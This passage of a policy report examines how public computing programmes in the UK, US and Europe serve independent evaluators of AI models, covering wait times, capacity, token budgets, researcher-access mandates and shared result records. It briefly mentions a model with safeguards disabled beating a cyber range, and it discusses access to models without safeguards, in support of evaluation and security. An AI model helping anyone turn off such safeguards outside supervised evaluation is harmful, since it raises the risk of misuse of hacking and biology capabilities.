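In the US, the main public machines in NAIRR have 1,360 GPUs of the same generation, which can provide 11.9 million GPU-hours a year. NAIRR added about 500 research teams and educators in the year to September 2026. If it had sole use of those GPUs, it could have given each new team or educator about 24,000 GPU-hours on average. The real average on these chips must be much lower because NAIRR shares the machines with other users, though many projects use older chips or donated services instead.

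### Compared with the AI industry

Anthropic has access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips through an agreement to use a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee, according to Olson's column of December 2026. That is 40 times as many as Isambard-AI has. If they ran constantly, they would match Isambard-AI's yearly output in nine days and the entire Open Access budget in about 36 hours. The comparison is rough because the chips may not all be the same type, and it covers only one data centre.

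The gap between countries is even wider. *UK public-sector AI compute*, an unofficial tracker, counts 22 AI-exaflops of public capacity against a target of 420. One AI-exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second at the low precision that AI models use. For the US, the tracker uses Epoch AI's estimate that the largest AI data centres hold the equivalent of 4.146 million H100 chips. That is about 16,400 AI-exaflops, or 750 times the UK figure. Most of that hardware belongs to or serves technology companies, so American academics can't apply for time on it.

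Government announcements can make Britain's total public compute seem to be growing faster than it is. The page description for DSIT's *Targeted energy bill support and simpler access to legal guidance* (2026) said supercomputing capacity would "increase sixfold". That figure applied only to Cambridge's smaller centre, so national capacity rose by far less.

It is more useful to compare how much compute each side could use for testing, since evaluators don't need to match what a company uses for training. If Anthropic used just 1% of those 220,000 chips to test its models, it would have 2,200 chips, about two fifths as many as Isambard-AI has. A university team can check a sample of a developer's results, but it would struggle to repeat a large testing programme in full.

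### Has demand exceeded supply?

In November 2026 the government published an evaluation of AIRR by the consultancy London Economics. It covers the setup and early operation of Dawn and Isambard-AI. Salmon reports that 43 universities ran 414 projects on the machines and that capacity met demand. But London Economics saw signs that capacity had begun to limit demand, particularly since the Sovereign AI fund started giving computing time to start-ups.

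The University of Bristol, by contrast, says every call for time on Isambard-AI in its first year was oversubscribed. Olson reports that some applicants have asked for ten times the computing available.

Both accounts can be true, because a call can be oversubscribed while the machine has spare capacity. Suppose UKRI offers 8 million GPU-hours and receives requests for 16 million. It must turn down half of the hours requested, even if some chips are idle that month, because it fixed the size of the call in advance. The winners may also use less than they asked for. UKRI plans for this with the Turing fellows by monitoring their use and moving hours that stay unused for long periods.

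Requests are also a poor measure of need when the computing is free. An applicant who isn't sure whether a project needs 200,000 or 400,000 GPU-hours has little reason to ask for the smaller amount, unless a large request seems likely to fail.

Surveys of users are favourable, but they cover only people who were given time on the machines. The vast majority of AIRR users told London Economics that the benefits outweighed the time and resources needed to get access. In a separate survey in May 2026, 87% of Isambard-AI's users said they were doing work that they couldn't otherwise have done. People who applied unsuccessfully, or never applied, might have answered differently.

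London Economics studied Isambard-AI's early months, and the machine has since become much busier. Its director, Simon McIntosh-Smith, said that the growth to nearly 4,000 users had surprised even the centre and the government. The machine is now more than 90% busy, so capacity probably limits what new users can get.

There don't seem to be comparable demand figures for NAIRR. NSF publishes the number of projects it has supported, but this doesn't show how many it rejected or how much computing time applicants wanted. The recent rise in the number of new teams could reflect more applicants, more computing or smaller awards. The total hours requested would also be an imperfect measure of demand, because the NAIRR Pilot set no upper limit on requests.

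### The Technopolis estimate

The government also asked Technopolis, another consultancy, to estimate how much AI computing the whole country needs. Salmon reports an estimate of 33 to 40 billion GPU-hours a year, measured as time on an H100, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031. He also reports that national programmes meet around 15% of current demand.

The two figures are inconsistent if both refer to GPU-hours. Fifteen per cent of 33 billion is about 5 billion, or 104 times what Isambard-AI could supply in a year. The total is also hard to believe, because it would take 3.8 to 4.6 million H100s running constantly, roughly the tracker's figure for the largest AI data centres in the US.

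"Billions" may be a typo for "millions", but correcting it wouldn't resolve the discrepancy. If the estimate were in millions, Isambard-AI alone could meet the country's entire demand, since it can supply more than 40 million GPU-hours a year. For its output to equal 15% of demand, total demand would have to be about 318 million GPU-hours, a hundredth of the lower estimate.

A more likely explanation is that the figures measure different things. In the survey for Technopolis & London Economics' study, *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, each organisation was asked for one response. The 15% could be an average across those responses, in which a small laboratory counts as much as a large company. The billions could come from a broader model that includes commercial services, such as answering chatbot users' questions.

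Technopolis itself warns that the survey probably over-represents people who already use national machines, so if the 15% comes from the survey, it is probably too high. London Economics worked on both this survey and the AIRR evaluation, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

Neither number is a safe basis for calculating how much more computing evaluators need. The growth rate may be more reliable, because a mistake in the units would probably affect the estimates for both years. Demand would grow 28- to 33-fold by 2031, while the government has promised to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030. If the forecast is right, the public share of British AI computing could fall even if the expansion finishes on time.

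That would matter to academics more than to companies, which make heavy use of commercial clouds. National facilities provide just under a third of the computing that academics use. Evaluators may also face competition from the arts and humanities, where Technopolis found the fastest growth in research mentioning AI, more than 200% over five years.

### How long a team waits

The table shows how long researchers wait under each programme. The times for NAIRR are the longest that applicants should expect.

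| Route | Period measured | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AIRR Gateway | Application to access | About a month |
| AIRR Open Access | Opening of the call to earliest start | 81 days |
| AIRR Open Access | Closing date to earliest start | 38 days |
| AIRR hours for Turing fellows | Deadline for the form to start of the programme | 219 days |
| NAIRR start-up project | Application to decision | 2 weeks |
| NAIRR standard project | Application to access | Up to 3 months, plus 1 to 3 weeks |

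Most of these waits are short for research funding but long compared with the time between model releases. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and introduced Claude Fable 5.2 in November. An American team that applied to NAIRR by October 15 for a public machine to host a test of Opus 5.5 might not get access until early February 2027, more than two months after Fable 5.2 went on sale.

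At the speed NAIRR promised in its 2024 guidance, the team would usually have had its answer by the end of November, after the release of Fable 5.2 but early enough to add the newer model to the study.

For British teams, waiting for a call to open can be a bigger problem than the time the call takes. The Open Access call closed on July 17, and the UK government's AIRR page lists no replacement route for large allocations. By early December, academics who needed more than a Gateway award had waited over four months for a chance to apply, longer than the 81 days from the last call's opening to its earliest start date.

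With an open-weight model, the wait for computing adds to the model's lag behind the closed frontier. If a team chose Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lags by 93 days, waited 81 days for computing and then spent six months on the project, its results would describe a level of ability that closed models had reached about a year earlier.

A long-term award avoids most of this delay. The Turing fellows had to say in February what they needed for a programme that began in October, but a fellow can now start testing a new open-weight model within days of its release and can revise their request once a year.

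Even this arrangement suits steady work better than evaluation. An evaluator might use very little computing for four months and then need a lot in the week after a model release. UKRI might conclude from the quiet months that the fellow didn't need the hours, and could then give them to someone else. A fellow who plans to work this way should probably explain the pattern in the formal request.

### Which evaluations can wait

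A three-month delay does little harm to some studies and ruins others.

| Study | Effect of a three-month delay |
|---|---|
| Designing a new test | Small, if the team applies while it is still writing the tasks |
| Examining an open-weight model's activations | Small, because the weights stay the same |
| Finding flaws in an existing benchmark | Moderate, if people are relying on its scores in the meantime |
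| Checking a developer's claims about a new model | Large, because many customers will already have chosen |
| Looking for a dangerous ability in a new model | Very large, because people may already be using it |
| Studying a closed model that is about to be retired | Possibly fatal to the study |

The most urgent studies in the table are mostly tests of closed models, which don't run on public GPUs. A team with money for tokens and a test that needs little hardware can start the day the model is released. The wait for public compute affects a closed-model study mainly when the test needs GPUs, as MLE-bench does.

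Waiting for an award of public compute can also delay urgent tests of open-weight models. If a new version of Kimi turned out to be unusually good at hacking, outsiders would want to know within days, and a month's wait for a Gateway award would be too long. A research team could rent GPUs or buy tokens from a commercial host for the first tests, then use public compute for the slower work of finding out how the model hacks.

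Teams can prepare for a release by building and checking their tests on an older model. AISI spent five months working on its Zero Energy cyber range, much longer than an 81-day wait for computing. A university team with a project of that size could apply for computing time when it began the design, without delaying the project. This works best when the team already knows how much computing it will need, which is often hard to tell before the test exists.

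### Does evaluation need much computing?

One could reasonably object that these shortages shouldn't matter much, because testing a model takes far less computing than training one. Tice and colleagues needed 60,000 GPU-hours to train three small models. That would be enough for 33 full runs of MLE-bench, or to run Kimi K3.1 Pro on 20 GPUs for about four months.

A rough national estimate supports the objection. Suppose 50 British groups each tested four new open-weight models a year and used 5,000 GPU-hours per model. For a model as large as Kimi, 5,000 GPU-hours might cover two or three full runs of the TerminalBench example without caching, and many more with it. Together, the groups would use 1 million GPU-hours, or about 2% of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity, which the government could reserve without building anything.

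The estimate depends heavily on how long the tests run. If the 50 groups let their agents use 25 times as many tokens, which is within the range AISI found useful for recent models, they would need about 25 million GPU-hours, more than half of the machine. UKRI would then have to take computing time away from projects on cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Few groups would need that many tokens for every test, but those looking for dangerous abilities have good reason to use them.

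Demand would also arrive in bursts. With Isambard-AI 90% busy, about 545 of its chips are free, enough for 27 copies of Kimi at 20 chips each. If all 50 groups wanted to start in the week after a release, almost half would have to wait, even though they would use little compute over the whole year. They could avoid this by sharing a copy or taking turns.

For most evaluations, then, the wait for access is a bigger problem than the size of the machine. Staffing can be a tighter limit than either. The Bristol centre has about 35 staff and nearly 4,000 users, more than 100 per staff member, so a group without its own engineer wouldn't get much out of a bigger award.

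More hardware helps least when evaluators lack access to closed models. In June 2026, the White House briefly barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's advanced models, according to Olson. During the ban, a British university team could not have tested either model, even with unlimited time on Isambard-AI.

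## What are other public programmes and reform proposals doing about the gaps?

Europe gives out some public GPU time within two working days, but only to companies. New US programmes are adding staff and shared hardware. A few public computing centres now run open-weight models as a service. None of the programmes in the table promises academics money for closed models.

| Programme | Who may apply | Size of award | Time to access | Closed models |
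|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC AI for Science | Universities, public bodies, firms in EU research projects | 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours, for 6 months | Up to a month after a cut-off date | Not mentioned |
| EuroHPC Regular Access | Researchers in any science | Varies, for a year | Up to 4 months after a cut-off date | Not mentioned |
| EuroHPC Playground | Small firms and start-ups | Small, for 1 to 3 months | 2 working days | Not mentioned |
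| EuroHPC Fast Lane | Small firms and start-ups | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours, for up to 3 months | Approval in 4 working days | Not mentioned |
| Nexus (US) | US researchers | Depends on peer review | Depends on the ACCESS process | Not mentioned |
| NSF regional hubs (US) | Researchers and students in each hub's region | Each hub decides | First proposals were due in November 2026 | Only if a hub's partners pay |

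### Europe's AI Factories

The EU and national governments buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU). EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* lists 19 AI Factories, which provide computing and technical support, and 13 linked Antennas, including one in the UK. The hardware is among the best that any public programme offers. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) puts its JUPITER machine in the world's top ten, and a second machine of that class, Alice Recoque, is due in 2027.

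Academics mainly apply through EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025). It covers research that relies on AI models, including large language models, so evaluations seem to fit it at least as well as they fit Britain's last Open Access call. Experts review each proposal, and awards then follow the order of submission. The next cut-off is December 11, 2026. Cut-offs this year were six to nine weeks apart, so a team that just missed one could wait about three months in total.

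The awards range from 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours, according to *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025) by IT4I, the Czech national supercomputing centre. If each node had four GPUs, like Isambard-AI's, the smallest award would equal 80,000 GPU-hours, or eight Gateway awards. That would be enough to run Kimi K3.1 Pro on five such nodes for 4,000 hours, almost the full six months. EuroHPC's machines differ, so the number of nodes Kimi needs would vary, and busy sections of a machine may be unavailable.

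British academics may be able to apply too. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* list the UK as eligible for the EU's share of time on machines acquired before 2020. Access is free, and users agree to acknowledge the support and submit a report. This could be the best way for a British team that missed AIRR's July deadline to get a large award, but the team would first need to check which machines are open to it.

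The quickest routes are for industry. LUMI, the Finnish host of one of the machines, describes the Playground and Fast Lane schemes, which are free for small AI firms, in *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*. A start-up with a new evaluation tool could have 50,000 GPU-hours approved within a week, while a university group with the same tool would have to wait for a cut-off and peer review. Regular Access is even slower. LUMI listed only two cut-offs for it in 2026, and both have passed.

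EuroHPC also has Benchmark and Development routes with monthly cut-offs. EuroHPC JU expects to give access within two to three weeks of an application. "Benchmark" probably refers to software speed here, as it does in AIRR's guidance, but a team could still use such an award to measure how many tokens per second Kimi produces before applying for a larger one.

### New US hardware and staff

In October 2026 the Georgia Institute of Technology opened Nexus, a supercomputer it developed with the University of Illinois using $20 million from NSF. At least 90% of its capacity will go to researchers across the country through ACCESS, and it will also contribute to NAIRR, according to Georgia Tech (2026). Nexus combines conventional supercomputing with cloud-based services, and Georgia Tech says researchers can run demanding projects on it for longer periods. This could suit agent evaluations, where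 a team would like to start a model once and leave it running for weeks, if the machine's job limits allow it.

NSF's other large addition is a $100 million programme of regional hubs. Under the *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026), universities can form consortia with state governments, companies and charities. NSF expects to make about ten awards of $4 million to $12 million, each lasting five years, with no more than one per state or multi-state region. The first proposals were due on November 4, 2026, and the next deadline is a year later.

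Consortia can't spend NSF's money on hardware, cloud services or "other AI systems or services", which seems to include API tokens, so they have to fund these themselves. NSF says Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Dell are among the organisations that intend to help, but none of those four sells a leading closed model. A hub could still use state or philanthropic money for tokens if its members wanted them.

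The NSF award can pay for staff, whom evaluators also need, including software engineers, security specialists and people who help researchers use the machines. A $10 million award averages $2 million a year. If half of that went to engineers at $200,000 each, including overheads, a hub could employ five. They would be a real help to a university group that knows how to design a test but not how to serve a 2.8-trillion-parameter model.

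The hubs may also help meet the surge in demand for computing after a model release. NSF encourages them to connect to shared networks such as the National Research Platform, which pools hardware from many institutions, so they can borrow capacity at busy times and lend it at others. Internet2 (2026), a networking organisation for US universities, announced in September that it was working with Cisco to add AI capacity to that platform.

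The main drawback is uneven coverage, since ten hubs may not reach every state and a researcher outside them gains little. The programme is also for "AI-enabled scientific discovery", so a team that studies deception or hacking might again have to argue that its work counts as science support. Each hub will design its own process for awarding time, and some may be more open to evaluation research than others.

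### What the National Academies advised

NSF asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, how to manage its computing programmes. The resulting report is *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* (2026). The summary in the National Academies' *Future Directions for NSF's Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* warns that hardware costs and user numbers are growing faster than public investment. It recommends partnerships with other agencies and vendors, and a higher status for computing within NSF.

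The committee also wants NSF to concentrate on what researchers need most but can't get from their own institutions. For evaluation, this principle favours hosting models and negotiating access to them over covering small API bills. Most universities could pay a $500 API bill if they chose to, but very few could host Kimi for a semester, and no single university has much power to negotiate access to the internals of Claude Fable 5.2.

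Vendor partnerships could give NSF that bargaining power if it asked for research access as well as discounts. Fixed-term contracts would also be safer for long studies than donations like NAIRR's, several of which were on pause by January 2026.

### A public budget for tokens

A public fund that paid API bills would be the most direct replacement for developer credits. Hugging Face comes close to asking for one when it says credible evaluations need money that universities don't currently allocate as research computing. But it doesn't propose that governments buy tokens, so a public token fund is an inference from its argument.

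Such a fund could be fairly cheap. If 50 university groups each tested four new closed models a year with three scaffolds, at the TerminalBench example's price of $1,840 a run, each group would spend about $22,000 a year and the fund would cost about $1.1 million a year. That is about a sixth of what NSF pays each year for NAIRR's operations center.

If every agent ran longer and used 25 times as many tokens, the tokens alone would cost about $25 million, so the fund would need a way to decide which teams get long runs. One option is to give small awards quickly, and larger ones to teams whose first results show that performance is still rising when the agent reaches its token limit.

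Public funding of $1.1 million a year wouldn't get researchers past the safeguards on hacking and biology, which only the developer can relax. This is a more serious problem than the government paying AI companies, at prices they set, to find out whether their products are safe. The sum is not large, and governments already buy equipment from companies whose products they regulate.

### Publicly run models

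As another remedy, several public centres already run open-weight models for everyone instead of lending out GPUs. Bristol's planned service and the US National Deep Inference Fabric take the same approach.

The *Aitta Inference Service* runs on the Finnish supercomputer LUMI. When a request arrives, Aitta gets a node through the job scheduler, loads the model and passes the request on. It uses the same request format as OpenAI's API, so a team can often adapt existing evaluation software by changing the address and the model name. Its documentation lists automated model evaluation as a use.

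Researchers still have to go through an application process to use Aitta. CSC, the Finnish centre behind the service, states in *Aitta* that users need at least one active LUMI project. CSC also warns against using the service for sensitive data, which rules out tests on real patient records.

In May 2026, Argonne National Laboratory launched a service that offers open-science researchers across the US a range of language models run on its own machines, according to TechIntelPro's *Argonne Launches AI Inference Service for Open Science* (2026). Smaller institutions can do this too. The University of Tartu's *OpenAI-compatible LLM API with access to chat, transcription, and embedding models* offers models including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. Both are good enough for developing a test and finding its broken tasks, but neither is a substitute for Kimi K3.1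 Pro.

A public copy of Kimi is harder to justify if the only aim is cheap tokens. Twenty GPUs running all year at $2.50 an hour each would cost $438,000. At the rough speed estimated earlier, they would process about 82 billion tokens. Moonshot would charge about $177,000 for that many tokens, before any discount for cached input. The speed estimate could be off by a factor of two or three, so a well-tuned public service might match Moonshot's price but probably wouldn't beat it by much.

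A public service would be worth the extra cost if it also offered stable model versions, published settings and access to activations. A plain chat API for models that are already cheap elsewhere would bring a small benefit, mainly by saving researchers the trouble of getting a budget approved.

### A fast route reserved for evaluation

The European Playground scheme is evidence that a public programme can award GPU time in days. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) describes a short application, a check of eligibility and technical fit, and no competition between applicants. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* offers medium-sized awards, also on a first-come, first-served basis. These schemes suggest that a similar route could be opened to academics who test new models, although EuroHPC reserves both for firms.

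The slow part of the review could happen before the model exists. A team would submit its test plan, show that the test works on an older model and estimate the GPU-hours it needs. Once reviewers had approved the plan, the award would stay open for a year. When a new version of Kimi came out, the team would only need to tell the computing centre that it was ready to start.

By the earlier estimate for 50 British groups, this would take about 2% of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity, which would cost $2.5 million to rent. But 2% of its chips could hold only five copies of Kimi at once, so groups testing the same model would have to share copies.

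Computing centres could give evaluators priority over other jobs instead of dedicated hardware. Centres could reasonably object to keeping chips idle for a model that might arrive in March or in June, but with this arrangement they could run interruptible work in the meantime. UKRI and BIST already reserve the right to pause Open Access projects for urgent needs, so British users have accepted a version of this.

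Deciding what counts as an evaluation would be harder. If one route takes two days and another takes three months, many applicants will call their projects evaluations to use the faster route. A programme could limit this by requiring a test plan before the model's release and results soon after it. Some people would still get around the rule, but a cap of 5,000 or 10,000 GPU-hours per test would limit how much computing time they could take.

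The route would do little for closed models, except in tests such as MLE-bench that need GPUs of their own.

### A duty to give researchers access

Some obstacles exist only because developers control who can use their models and how. Governments could require developers to give qualified researchers access. A binding requirement would go further than the EU's Code of Practice, the structured access in the CREATE AI Act or the safe harbour proposed by Longpre and colleagues if companies no longer chose the researchers.

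An independent body would then vet applicants, as Longpre and colleagues suggested universities could do. The direct cost to the public might be small, since two full-time staff could check 200 applications a year if each took two days. Developers would pay for the tokens. For the 50 groups in the example above, these would cost about $1.1 million a year at retail prices, which is trivial for companies of this size.

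Security is a much bigger concern than cost. With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra beat AISI's hardest cyber range, and a university laboratory is an easier target for thieves than AISI. Each additional person with access to a model without safeguards makes a leak or misuse more likely. This is a strong argument against giving all vetted researchers everything they might want.

That argument is much weaker against a limited duty. Governments could require developers to give vetted academics ordinary API access, a right to publish and an appeal if they lose their accounts. This would not give anyone access to a more dangerous model, since ordinary customers can already buy access to the same one. Tests that require turning off the model's safeguards or seeing its activations could be limited to far fewer people, working under supervision on the developer's computers.

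Even the limited version would need a deadline, because access six months after a model's release would come too late to check the developer's claims.

### Shared records of results

Different teams often pay for the same test of the same model. Hugging Face gives the example of a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist who each run overlapping benchmarks and publish little more than a score. It also reports that an independent reproduction of HAL cost about $46,000, slightly more than the original.

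The EvalEval Coalition, a group that works on AI evaluation, has proposed Every Eval Ever, a common format for evaluation results. It includes a standard description of each run, software that checks whether a file is valid, and tools that convert results from popular evaluation programs such as HELM and Inspect AI into this format. Dozens of contributors have added results to a public collection.

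A team could use such records to avoid paying to rerun baselines. HAL spent an average of about $4,400 per model across its nine benchmarks. A team comparing a new model with HAL's nine models could reuse the old results and pay about $4,400 to run one model instead of about $44,000 to run ten. This works only if the new run uses the same tasks, scaffold and token limit, which the team can't learn from an accuracy score alone.

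Hugging Face argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shrinking benchmarks combined, but it doesn't show the calculation. The claim looks optimistic for agent tests, because using a result twice halves the cost per use, while keeping only tasks of medium difficulty cuts the cost by 50% to 71%. The two approaches can be combined, though, and sharing results doesn't require dropping the hardest tasks.

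Funders could make depositing a file a condition of an award, since it takes almost no effort once the software exists. NAIRR already requires open results, and EuroHPC requires a final report. Putting the results in a common format would add perhaps a day or two of work to a study that took months.

Publishing complete records can also spoil a test, because transcripts contain the tasks and often the solutions, and a developer may accidentally train its next model on them. Transcripts from a hacking test might also contain working attacks. A sensible compromise would be to publish the scores, settings and token counts, and give the transcripts only to researchers who agree not to repost them. Some teams will want to rerun the test anyway, particularly if the original results came from the company that built the model.
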